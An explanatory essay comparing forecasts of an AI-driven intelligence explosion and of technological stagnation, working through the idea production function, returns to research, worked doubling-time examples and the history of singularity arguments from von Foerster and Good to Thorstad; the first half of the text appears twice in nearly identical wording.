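# Intelligence explosion or technological stagnation: the arguments and evidence from 1960 to 2026

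## What the two forecasts say and the equation they share

Technological progress is growth in what people can produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. One long-run forecast is that progress will slow towards a halt, because each new idea takes more research than the last and the populations that supply researchers will shrink. The opposing forecast is that artificial intelligence will take over research, including research on AI itself, and that this will produce better AI for still more research, so that progress speeds up with no early limit. *What if we could automate invention?* (2022), by the economist Matt Clancy, compares these two futures and asks whether anything lies between them. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which Tom Davidson wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finds both plausible.

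Growth could also continue at today's pace, though probably not over the very long run. Income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years, according to Charles Jones's *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). If an economy grew at 2% a year for another 10,000 years, it would be about 10^86 times its present size. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *This can't go on* that the galaxy has too few atoms to support an economy that large. His argument doesn't settle what will happen in the next hundred years.

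Many people on both sides start from the same equation but disagree about what counts as research effort and about the size of two exponents.

### Steady, slowing and accelerating growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which something rises in a year, and a doubling time is how long it takes to double. Under the "rule of 70", the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the growth rate in percent. A quantity growing at 2% a year doubles in about 35 years, and one growing at 35% a year doubles in about two.

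Economists call growth steady when its rate is constant, which means that each doubling takes the same time. A graph of steady growth bends upwards, so people often mistake it for accelerating growth. Growth accelerates only when each doubling takes less time than the one before, and it slows when each doubling takes longer, even though technology is still improving.

Clancy illustrates all three cases with a staircase. Each step up multiplies the energy a civilisation can use by ten, and takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the step below. If the number of inventors doubles every century, civilisation climbs one step a century for ever. If the number stays fixed, each step takes twice as long as the last. If robots do the inventing, and a civilisation can build ten times as many of them after each step, the work doubles but the workforce grows tenfold, so each step takes a fifth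 as long as the last. The first step then takes a century, the second twenty years, the third four years and the fourth less than one. The work needed per step grows at the same rate in all three cases, and only the growth in the number of inventors differs.

Technology, unlike energy, has no natural unit, so economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP) as a proxy. TFP is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If output rises by 3% in a year when labour and capital together rise by 1%, TFP has risen by about 2%. Because TFP growth is whatever output growth labour and capital don't explain, it includes changes that have nothing to do with invention. For example, TFP rises when workers move from badly run firms to well-run ones. Jones also objects that American statisticians count software and research spending as ordinary capital, like machine tools, which removes part of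 innovation's contribution from TFP.

The problem is worse for AI researchers. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of chess programs. Their Elo chess ratings have risen roughly linearly, but because Elo is a logarithmic scale, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially. A claim that AI progress is "accelerating" therefore means little without a specified scale.

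### Two kinds of stagnation

Technological stagnation is a lasting fall in the rate of technological progress, in the extreme case to zero. Economists usually use "secular stagnation" to mean a different problem, a chronic lack of demand. Households and firms want to save more than anyone wants to invest, even with interest rates at zero, so the economy runs below its capacity. Alvin Hansen popularized the phrase in this sense in 1938, and Larry Summers revived it in 2013.

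Robert Gordon, the economist most closely associated with the forecast of slow growth, blurs this distinction a little by using the phrase "secular stagnation" for his own view. Gordon (2015), in *Secular Stagnation*, describes the America of 1938 as short of demand but well supplied with productive capacity, and the America of 2015 as the reverse. Elsewhere he says explicitly that he and Summers are discussing different aspects of America's growth problem. The historians of economics Backhouse and Boianovsky also place Summers on the demand side and Gordon on the supply side. The distinction matters for policy because government spending may cure a shortage of demand but does nothing directly to make new ideas easier to find.

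### The idea production function

The shared equation links the growth rate of technology to the research that produces it:

g = a · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and g is its growth rate. L is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, human or artificial. The constant a sets the units and reflects how productive researchers are in general. Economists call this equation an idea production function.

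The exponent λ (lambda) describes how growth responds when more people work at once. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. With λ = 0.5, they produce only 41% more because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, an effect economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth that a given number of researchers can produce. This is usually called "fishing out", because the easiest ideas, like the easiest fish, are caught first. Research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of effort, is g divided by L, and it falls as A rises whenever β is above zero.

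The total number of researchers matters, rather than the number per head of population, because people can share an idea without using it up. Jones points out that a million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once.

Jones uses this function to explain why American growth may fall and how automation could raise it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) uses the same function, with different letters, to estimate how much AI systems doing research might speed up technological progress.

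Rearranging and adding up over time gives a second form, which Jones works out in an appendix:

A^β = A₀^β + β · a · (the running total of L^λ since the start)

A₀ is the starting level of technology. The level after that depends on how much research people have done in total, after a discount for duplication, so the growth of technology depends on how that total grows.

### Four paths for research effort

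Suppose first that research effort grows at a constant rate n, say because the population does. L^λ then grows at the rate λn, which pushes g up, and A^β grows at the rate βg, which pulls g down. The growth rate holds still only where the two cancel:

g = λn / β

If technology grows faster than this rate, ideas get harder to find faster than the number of researchers grows, and growth slows. If technology grows more slowly than this rate, growth picks up. With λ = 1, β = 2 and research effort growing at 2% a year, technology grows at 1% a year indefinitely. Doubling the number of researchers overnight would immediately double the growth rate, which would then gradually return to 1%. Technology would end up about 41% more advanced than it would otherwise have been. Growth would stay permanently higher only if research effort grew at a faster rate.

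Hold research effort constant and the growth rate fades towards zero:

g = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

where g₀ is the starting rate and t is time in years. Starting from 2% with β = 1, growth is 1% after 50 years and 0.5% after 150. Technology still has no upper limit here. It doubles in 50 years, doubles again in the next 100 and again in the 200 after that.

Shrinking effort is harsher. If research effort falls at a rate η (eta) each year, technology approaches a ceiling:

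A_max = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ / (λ · η))^(1/β)

If λ = β = 1, technology starts out growing at 2% a year, and the research force shrinks by 1% a year, then all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level. That is enough to triple technology, and it can never rise further. Even if ideas were not getting harder to find (β = 0), the same numbers would limit technology to about 7.4 times today's level. Jones developed this case in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), and it is the mathematical basis for the strongest form of the stagnation forecast.

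In all of these cases research effort follows its own course, whatever technology does. The forecast of acceleration drops that assumption. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computer chips, and let A measure how efficiently the software uses those chips. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers running on the same hardware. Ord writes this as L = C · A, where C is the computing power, and substituting it into the equation gives

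g = a · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Technology now appears with two opposing exponents. Better AI adds researchers, which raises growth through λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which lowers growth through β. As A rises, growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, slows down if λ is smaller, and stays steady if they are equal. Steady growth then needs no increase in population or chips.

### The returns to research

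It is convenient to put the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, so that growth accelerates if r is above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces this ratio, under the name "returns to research", to a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It has a concrete meaning: r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

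Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with a numerical example. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output. Those 2 units increase its inputs by 1%. Later the inputs have doubled to 400. If output has also doubled, to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and growth is still 1%. If output has quadrupled to 80, it reinvests 8 units and growth is 2%, rising to 4% once inputs double and output quadruples again. Both cases have a feedback loop, but growth accelerates only in the second. Many loose arguments about self-improving AI wrongly treat the loop itself as proof of an explosion. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that below the threshold of 1, each round of progress yields less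 than the next round requires.

In principle, r can be estimated from historical data. Under steady growth, technology grows at λn/β, which is r times the growth rate of research effort, so dividing the first rate by the second gives r. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this as the conventional way to judge whether the loop would explode, by checking whether algorithms have improved faster than their research inputs have grown. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

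### The loop with numbers in it

Suppose λ = 1, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With β = 0.8, the factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. With β = 1.25, each doubling takes 19% more time than the one before.

| Months taken | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
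|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third doubling | 9.1 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Sixth doubling | 6.0 | 12 | 28.5 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 | 12 | 57.1 |
| First ten together | 70 | 120 | 295 |

The columns are hard to tell apart for the first year or two, especially with noisy data. A reaches its tenth doubling, about a thousand times its starting level, in under six years on one path and nearly twenty-five on another.

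In the left-hand column, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total of 12 / (1 − 0.87), or about 93 months. The first five doublings take half of that time, the next five take half of what remains, and so on. At month 93, the equation gives an infinite A. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and it occurs in this version of the equation whenever r is even slightly above 1.

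In the right-hand column, where r is below 1, the loop slows down, but far less than research with a fixed workforce. With β = 1.25, the first three doublings would take 12, 28.5 and 68 months at constant effort, but 12, 14.3 and 17 months in the loop. There could therefore be a good deal of fast progress without an intelligence explosion.

### Why nothing becomes infinite

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to reach infinity. They expect the equation to stop matching reality before then. Similarly, exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish very well until the food runs out.

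Several things could end the acceleration, including a ceiling on A. Algorithms may approach the best possible use of a chip, or the training data may lack the information that further progress needs. Forethought similarly argues that r must fall below 1 as a system nears its physical limits, so accelerating growth is only one part of an S-shaped curve. If the ceiling in the example were a thousand times the starting level, the left-hand path would reach it around month 70, more than 20 months short of the singularity.

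Another limit is the time one trip around the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. People or AIs must design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can contribute to the next one. The equation treats this process as smooth and instantaneous. Ord shows that if the generation time has any minimum above zero, a singularity is impossible, however large the gains per generation. Suppose each generation doubles A and none can take less than six months. The left-hand path then accelerates until its sixth doubling, after which it grows steadily, doubling twice a year. That is much slower than the infinite series, but I would still call it fast.

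## What the two forecasts say and the equation they share

Technological progress is growth in what people can produce from a given amount of labour and equipment. There are two opposed forecasts of its long-run course. The first is that progress will slow towards a halt, because each new idea takes more research than the last and the populations that supply researchers will shrink. The second is that artificial intelligence will take over research, including research on AI itself. This research will produce better AI, which will do still more research, so progress will speed up without soon reaching a limit. *What if we could automate invention?* (2022), by the economist Matt Clancy, compares these two futures and asks whether any outcome lies between them. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), by Tom Davidson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, examines both and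 finds both plausible.

Growth could also continue at today's pace, but probably not for thousands of years. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) reports that income per person in the United States has grown by around 2% a year for 150 years. After another 10,000 years of 2% growth, the economy would be about 10^86 times its present size, and *This can't go on* (Holden Karnofsky, Cold Takes) points out that the galaxy has too few atoms for an economy that large. This argument doesn't settle how fast the economy will grow over the next hundred years.

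Many people on both sides start from the same equation. They disagree about what counts as research effort and about the size of two exponents.

### Steady, slowing and accelerating growth

A growth rate is the percentage by which something rises in a year. Dividing 70 by that percentage gives the approximate doubling time in years, a shortcut called the "rule of 70". At 2% a year a quantity doubles in about 35 years, and at 35% a year in about two.

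Economists call growth steady when its rate is constant, which means that each doubling takes the same time. People mistake this for acceleration because a graph of steady growth bends upwards. Growth accelerates only when each doubling takes less time than the one before, and it slows when each takes longer, even though technology is still improving.

Clancy illustrates all three cases with a staircase. Each step multiplies the energy a civilisation can use by ten and takes twice as many years of inventors' work as the step below. If the number of inventors doubles every century, civilisation climbs one step a century for ever. If the number of inventors stays fixed, each step takes twice as long as the last. If robots do the inventing and a civilisation can build ten times as many of them after each step, the work doubles but the workforce grows tenfold, so each step takes a fifth as long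 as the last: a century, then twenty years, then four years, then less than one. The work required per step grows at the same rate in all three cases, and only the supply of inventors differs.

Technology, unlike energy, has no natural unit, so economists usually measure it by total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If output rises by 3% in a year when labour and capital together rise by 1%, TFP has risen by about 2%. Because TFP growth is whatever output growth remains after accounting for labour and capital, it includes gains unrelated to invention, such as those from workers moving from badly run firms to well-run ones. Jones also objects that American statisticians treat software and research spending as ordinary capital, like machine tools, which removes part of innovation's contribution from the TFP figure.

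The problem is worse for AI researchers. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings on chess's Elo scale have risen along a roughly straight line. Because Elo is logarithmic, the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A claim that AI progress is "accelerating" therefore means little unless it specifies the scale.

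### Two kinds of stagnation

Technological stagnation is a lasting fall in the rate of technological progress, in the extreme case to zero. Economists usually mean something different by "secular stagnation", a phrase Alvin Hansen introduced in 1938 and Larry Summers revived in 2013. Hansen and Summers used it to describe a chronic lack of demand, in which households and firms want to save more than anyone wants to invest, even with interest rates at zero, so the economy runs below its capacity.

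Robert Gordon, a prominent forecaster of slow growth, has confused matters a little by using the phrase "secular stagnation" for his own view. *Secular Stagnation* (Gordon 2015) describes the America of 1938 as short of demand but not of supply, and the America of 2015 as the reverse. Gordon says elsewhere that he and Summers are discussing different aspects of America's growth problem, and the historians of economics Backhouse and Boianovsky also place Summers on the demand side and Gordon on the supply side. The distinction matters for policy because government spending may cure a shortage of demand, but a general stimulus does not make new ideas easier to find.

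### The idea production function

The shared equation links the growth rate of technology to the research that produces it:

g = a · L^λ · A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology and g is its growth rate. L is research effort, which one can think of as the number of researchers, human or artificial. The constant a sets the units and includes researchers' general productivity. Economists call this equation an idea production function.

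The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much growth rises when more people do research at once. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. With λ = 0.5, they produce only 41% more because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way, which economists call "stepping on toes". The exponent β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find, an effect usually called "fishing out" because the easy fish are caught first. With β = 1, every doubling of technology halves the growth that a given research force can deliver. Research productivity, the progress per unit of effort, is g divided by L. For a given research force, it falls as A rises whenever β is above zero.

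The total number of researchers matters, rather than the number per head of population, because people can share an idea without using it up. In Jones's example, a million workers need a million computers, but someone has to write the code for a spreadsheet only once.

Jones uses this function to explain why American growth may fall and how automation could raise it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses the same function, with different letters, to estimate how much AI systems that do research might speed up technological progress.

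Rearranging and adding up over time gives a second form, which Jones derives in an appendix:

A^β = A₀^β + β · a · (the running total of L^λ since the start)

A₀ is the starting level of technology. So the level of technology depends on how much research people have done in total, after a discount for duplication, and its future path depends on how that total grows.

### Four paths for research effort

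Suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate n, say because the population does. L^λ then grows at the rate λn, which pushes g up, and A^β grows at the rate βg, which pulls g down. The growth rate holds still only where the two cancel:

g = λn / β

If technology grows faster than this rate, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort grows, and growth slows back toward it. If technology grows more slowly, growth picks up. With λ = 1, β = 2 and research effort growing at 2% a year, technology grows at 1% a year indefinitely. If a government doubled the number of researchers overnight, the growth rate would double immediately and then drift back to 1%. Technology would end up about 41% more advanced than it would have been otherwise. Growth would stay permanently higher only if research effort *grew* faster.

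Hold research effort constant and the growth rate fades towards zero:

g = g₀ / (1 + β · g₀ · t)

where g₀ is the starting rate and t is time in years. Starting from 2% with β = 1, growth is 1% after 50 years and 0.5% after 150. Technology still has no upper limit here. It doubles in 50 years, doubles again in the next 100 and again in the 200 after that.

Shrinking effort is harsher. If research effort falls at a rate η (eta) each year, technology approaches a ceiling:

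A_max = A₀ · (1 + β · g₀ / (λ · η))^(1/β)

For example, if λ = β = 1, the starting growth rate is 2%, and the research force shrinks by 1% a year, all future research adds up to 100 years of work at today's level, which limits technology to three times its current level. Even if ideas were not getting harder to find (β = 0), there would still be a limit, at about 7.4 times the current level. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, developed this case, the stagnation forecast in its strongest form.

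In all of these cases research effort follows its own course, whatever technology does. The forecast of acceleration drops that assumption. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of computer chips, and let A measure how efficiently the software uses those chips. Twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers running on the same hardware. Ord writes this as L = C · A, where C is the computing power, and substituting it into the equation gives

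g = a · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Better AI now raises growth through λ by adding researchers, and lowers it through β by using up the easier ideas. If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as A rises. If β is larger, growth slows down. If they are equal, growth stays steady, even without more people or chips.

### The returns to research

It is convenient to put the comparison as a ratio, r = λ/β, so that growth accelerates if r is above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes this ratio, under the name "returns to research", from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. It has a concrete meaning: r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which passes 1 at the same point.)

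Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) explains the threshold with a numerical example. A system has 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output and reinvests a tenth of that output, so its inputs grow by 2 units, or 1%. Later, its inputs have doubled to 400. If output has also doubled, to 40, the system reinvests 4 units and growth is still 1%. If output has quadrupled, to 80, it reinvests 8 units and growth is 2%, rising to 4% after another such round. Both cases have a feedback loop, but growth accelerates only in the second. Loose arguments about self-improving AI tend to treat the loop itself as proof of an explosion. Karthik Tadepalli writes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that below the threshold, each round of progress yields less than the next round requires.

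We can in principle estimate r from historical data. Under steady growth, technology grows at λn/β, which is r times the growth rate of research effort, so dividing technology's growth rate by that of research effort gives r. For AI software, r is above 1 if algorithms have improved faster than their research inputs have grown. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes this comparison as the conventional way to judge whether the loop would explode. Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1.

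### The loop with numbers in it

Suppose that λ = 1, AI does all the research, and the first doubling of A takes 12 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With β = 0.8, that factor is 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes about 87% as long as the one before. With β = 1.25, each doubling takes about 19% longer than the one before.

| Months taken | β = 0.8 (r = 1.25) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.25 (r = 0.8) |
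|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 10.4 | 12 | 14.3 |
| Third doubling | 9.1 | 12 | 17.0 |
| Sixth doubling | 6.0 | 12 | 28.5 |
| Tenth doubling | 3.4 | 12 | 57.1 |
| First ten together | 70 | 120 | 295 |

The columns are almost indistinguishable for the first year or two, especially with noisy data. The tenth doubling, which brings A to about a thousand times its starting level, comes in under six years with β = 0.8 and after nearly twenty-five with β = 1.25.

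With β = 0.8, the doubling times also shrink fast enough that the infinite series of them adds up to a finite total, about 93 months. The first five doublings take half of that time, the next five take half of what remains, and so on. At month 93 the equation gives an infinite A, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. This happens in this version of the equation whenever r is above 1, even slightly.

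Progress could still be fast for a good while without an intelligence explosion. With β = 1.25, progress in the loop slows down, but far less than it would with a fixed research workforce. The first three doublings take 12, 14.3 and 17 months in the loop, compared with 12, 28.5 and 68 months with a fixed workforce.

### Why nothing becomes infinite

Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects A to actually reach infinity. Researchers typically expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, just as exponential growth describes bacteria in a dish very well until the food runs out.

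A ceiling on A is one of several things that could end the acceleration. Algorithms may approach the best possible use of a chip, or the training data may lack the information that further progress needs. Forethought makes the same point in terms of r, which will fall below 1 as a system nears its physical limits, so growth accelerates only along one stretch of an S-shaped curve. If the ceiling in the example were a thousand times the starting level, the path with β = 0.8 would reach it by around month 70, more than 20 months before the singularity.

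Growth is also limited by how long one trip around the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. A person or an AI has to design, train and deploy a new system before it can contribute to the next one. The equation treats this process as smooth and instantaneous. Ord shows that if the generation time has any minimum above zero, a singularity is impossible, however large the gains per generation. Suppose each generation doubles A and none can take less than six months. With β = 0.8, growth would accelerate until the sixth doubling and then hold steady, with AI still becoming four times as efficient every year.

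However, some measures can go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, a system's average time between failures becomes infinite when its success rate reaches 100%.

So the date of the singularity is not a prediction. The equation is still useful for the period before it breaks down, and capability can grow a great deal in that period even if it is short. With β = 0.8, a thousandfold improvement happens within six years. The equation also identifies what to measure, which is λ, β and the growth of research effort. But Ord warns that returns observed over a finite period cannot show whether a process is heading for a singularity, because λ and β may not stay constant outside the range of the data, and real progress may not follow this kind of formula at all.

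### Three claims that people run together

Arguments about an intelligence explosion often conflate three claims: that AI will improve itself quickly, that all of science will speed up, and that economic output will speed up. Someone can accept one and reject the others.

When the subject is AI improving itself, A stands for the quality of AI and L for the work that goes into AI research. An intelligence explosion is a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability once AI does most of that work. Tadepalli defines a *software* intelligence explosion more narrowly, as a self-sustaining acceleration with the stock of chips and the number of human researchers both fixed. The worked example above is of this narrower kind. Even here the equation has a weakness, because it treats researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli notes that this implies some number of first-year computer science students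 would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. That is as hard to believe of the students as it is of a large number of mediocre AIs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the equation to science as a whole, with A as technology in general and L as the world's entire research force. A large enough jump in research effort will speed up science for a while even if r does not exceed 1. Ten times the effort raises growth tenfold at first if λ = 1, and about threefold if λ = 0.5, but growth then slows as ideas get harder to find. An explosion in AI software does not guarantee faster science in every field. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems where a computer can check the answer, and Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make such systems excel in fields without such checks.

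Economic output depends on workers, machines and raw materials as well as on ideas. The economists Trammell and Korinek distinguish machines that can replicate themselves, because AI has automated production, from machines that can improve themselves, because AI has automated research. They find that automating production would dramatically raise growth by itself, while automating research might not. Output could therefore boom without an intelligence explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) connects the claims through two feedback loops. Advances in each field of research help the others, and higher output pays for more research.

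"Explosive growth" can mean any growth whose rate keeps rising, or it can mean world output growing by 30% a year or more, which would double the economy in under three years. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion don't always include explosive economic growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion that will accelerate science and technology, but argues that output probably won't accelerate nearly as much. The paper's reasons are that keeping a rich economy growing at 3% a year is already extremely hard, and that producing thirty times as much would take more of the resources now in use than the world has.

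## 1960 to 2000: the first singularity arguments and the long record of growth

In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population covering about two thousand years, and the curve became infinite on that date. They reasoned that more people produce better technology, which supports more people. Others later expected the same kind of feedback from machines that design machines.

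### An infinite population in 2026

The equation is

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people alive and t is the year. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero late in 2026. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population roughly doubles every time the remaining time halves. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the doubling times this implies: about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

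Von Foerster expected such a curve because people can communicate and cooperate. Animals in a crowded habitat compete for food, so their numbers grow more slowly as they multiply. He treated humanity as one team playing against nature that becomes more successful as it grows. The growth rate then rises with the population, almost in proportion to it on the fitted curve.

The exact day was a joke. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that von Foerster's paper gives a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The date has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive. The margin of error runs until 2032, but population stopped following the predicted curve long ago.

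| World population, billions | Von Foerster's equation | United Nations estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For thirty years the equation's predictions were, if anything, too low. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that they began to lose accuracy only around 1993.

It failed because of the demographic transition, the shift from high birth and death rates to low ones. For most of history, higher incomes meant more surviving children. According to Halperin's *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, any rise in wages in England before the Industrial Revolution let more babies survive, and the larger population then drove wages back down to subsistence. In the transition, death rates fall first because of medicine, sanitation and better food. Birth rates stay high for some decades,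 so population grows extremely fast. Birth rates then fall as children become less likely to die and more expensive to educate, women can earn more outside the home, and contraception gets cheaper. The world average fell from about five children per woman in the early 1960s to a little over two today.

Von Foerster's data ended in the middle phase, when deaths had fallen and births had not. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and is now below 1%, and some forecasters expect the population to shrink later this century. Better technology still made people richer, but they no longer used the extra income to raise more children, so the feedback between technology and population broke long before people ran out of room.

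### Good's argument, step by step

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, applied a similar feedback to machines in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument then runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine. (Good thought this more likely than not before 2000.)
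2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine can design machines better than people can. Since people designed the first one, it can design something better than itself.
4. Its successor can do the same, and so can every machine after that. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

He added that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

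Step 2 is hard to dispute. Step 3 is weaker than it looks, because the first machine might take thousands of people several decades to build, and might already be close to the best that anyone could build with the available hardware. Step 4 has a larger gap, because a chain of ever better machines need not lead to an explosion. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability, its successor scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before, so the next machines score 115, 117.5 and so on. Every machine designs a better one, but none reaches 120. Good needed a further premise about the size and speed of the gains, which he did not supply. In the terms of the idea production function, this is a premise about λ and β.

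Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. His singularity is a limit on prediction rather than a point where some quantity becomes infinite, since people cannot foresee what minds much smarter than their own will do. He also allowed for routes other than AI, such as computer networks, direct links between brains and computers, and improved human biology.

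In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045, mostly by extending exponential trends in computing. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), examines his claim in a 2001 essay that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded that rate only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil responds that GDP misses most of the value of digital goods. The university computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, while a smartphone that is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. FAI replies that if he is right, the gains from advanced AI may not appear in GDP either.

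The poor forecast counts against Kurzweil's inference that faster computers would bring faster economic growth. It doesn't test Good's argument, because AI systems did little AI research in those years.

### Does the growth assumption have any support?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad attacks the premise that Good left out. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but asks why anyone should expect their intelligence to keep growing at an accelerating rate through several further orders of magnitude. At 2% a year, a thousandfold gain would take almost 350 years. In one illustrative model in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim like that needs very strong evidence, and he uses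 von Foerster's curve as a warning about extrapolating from a period of fast growth.

The philosophical evidence is thin. David Chalmers (2010) defended a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Turing, who was somewhat more capable than the average person and helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him without being able to design a computer.

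Bostrom expressed the rate of improvement as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further progress. One of his reasons to expect low recalcitrance was that the first computer emulation of a human brain would be easy to speed up. Thorstad accepts that the first few improvements might come quickly, but finds no reason to think they would continue long enough to produce an intelligence explosion.

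Besides harder ideas and physical limits, Thorstad gives two more reasons for doubt. The first is that bottlenecks limit progress. If engineers speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. The second is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, exponential growth in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance.

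Defenders have decent replies to some of this. The gains in chess and Go are linear only on the Elo scale, so Ord's point about chess programs applies, though it doesn't help with weather forecasts. A tenfold speed-up of research would still be enormous, and engineers may later find ways to speed up the remaining tenth. Growth accelerates if r is above 1, even if ideas get harder to find. It also only has to continue long enough to take AI well past human ability.

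Thorstad is right that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom never showed that returns to AI research are high enough for an intelligence explosion, but his own reasons don't show that they are too low. Both sides need measurements of these returns, which the early authors didn't have.

How extraordinary accelerating growth seems depends on the period considered. Growth in the United States has shown no lasting acceleration since 1870, but over the last ten thousand years growth has accelerated a great deal.

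### More people, more ideas, more people

Michael Kremer explained this acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change: One Million B.C. to 1990* (1993). He assumed that every person is equally likely to have a useful idea and that everyone can use it. If ideas don't get harder to find, technology A grows at a rate proportional to the population L:

g = a · L

People live off a fixed amount of land, so each extra worker adds less than the one before. Total output is A · L^α, with α below 1, and output per person is A · L^(α−1). Whenever income rises above subsistence, population grows until income falls back. With income per person stuck at subsistence, L^(1−α) must rise in line with A, so population grows at the rate

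n = g / (1 − α) = a · L / (1 − α)

A population twice as large therefore grows at twice the percentage rate. Solving the equation gives a population proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the date of the singularity. This is von Foerster's curve with an exponent of exactly 1 instead of 0.99.

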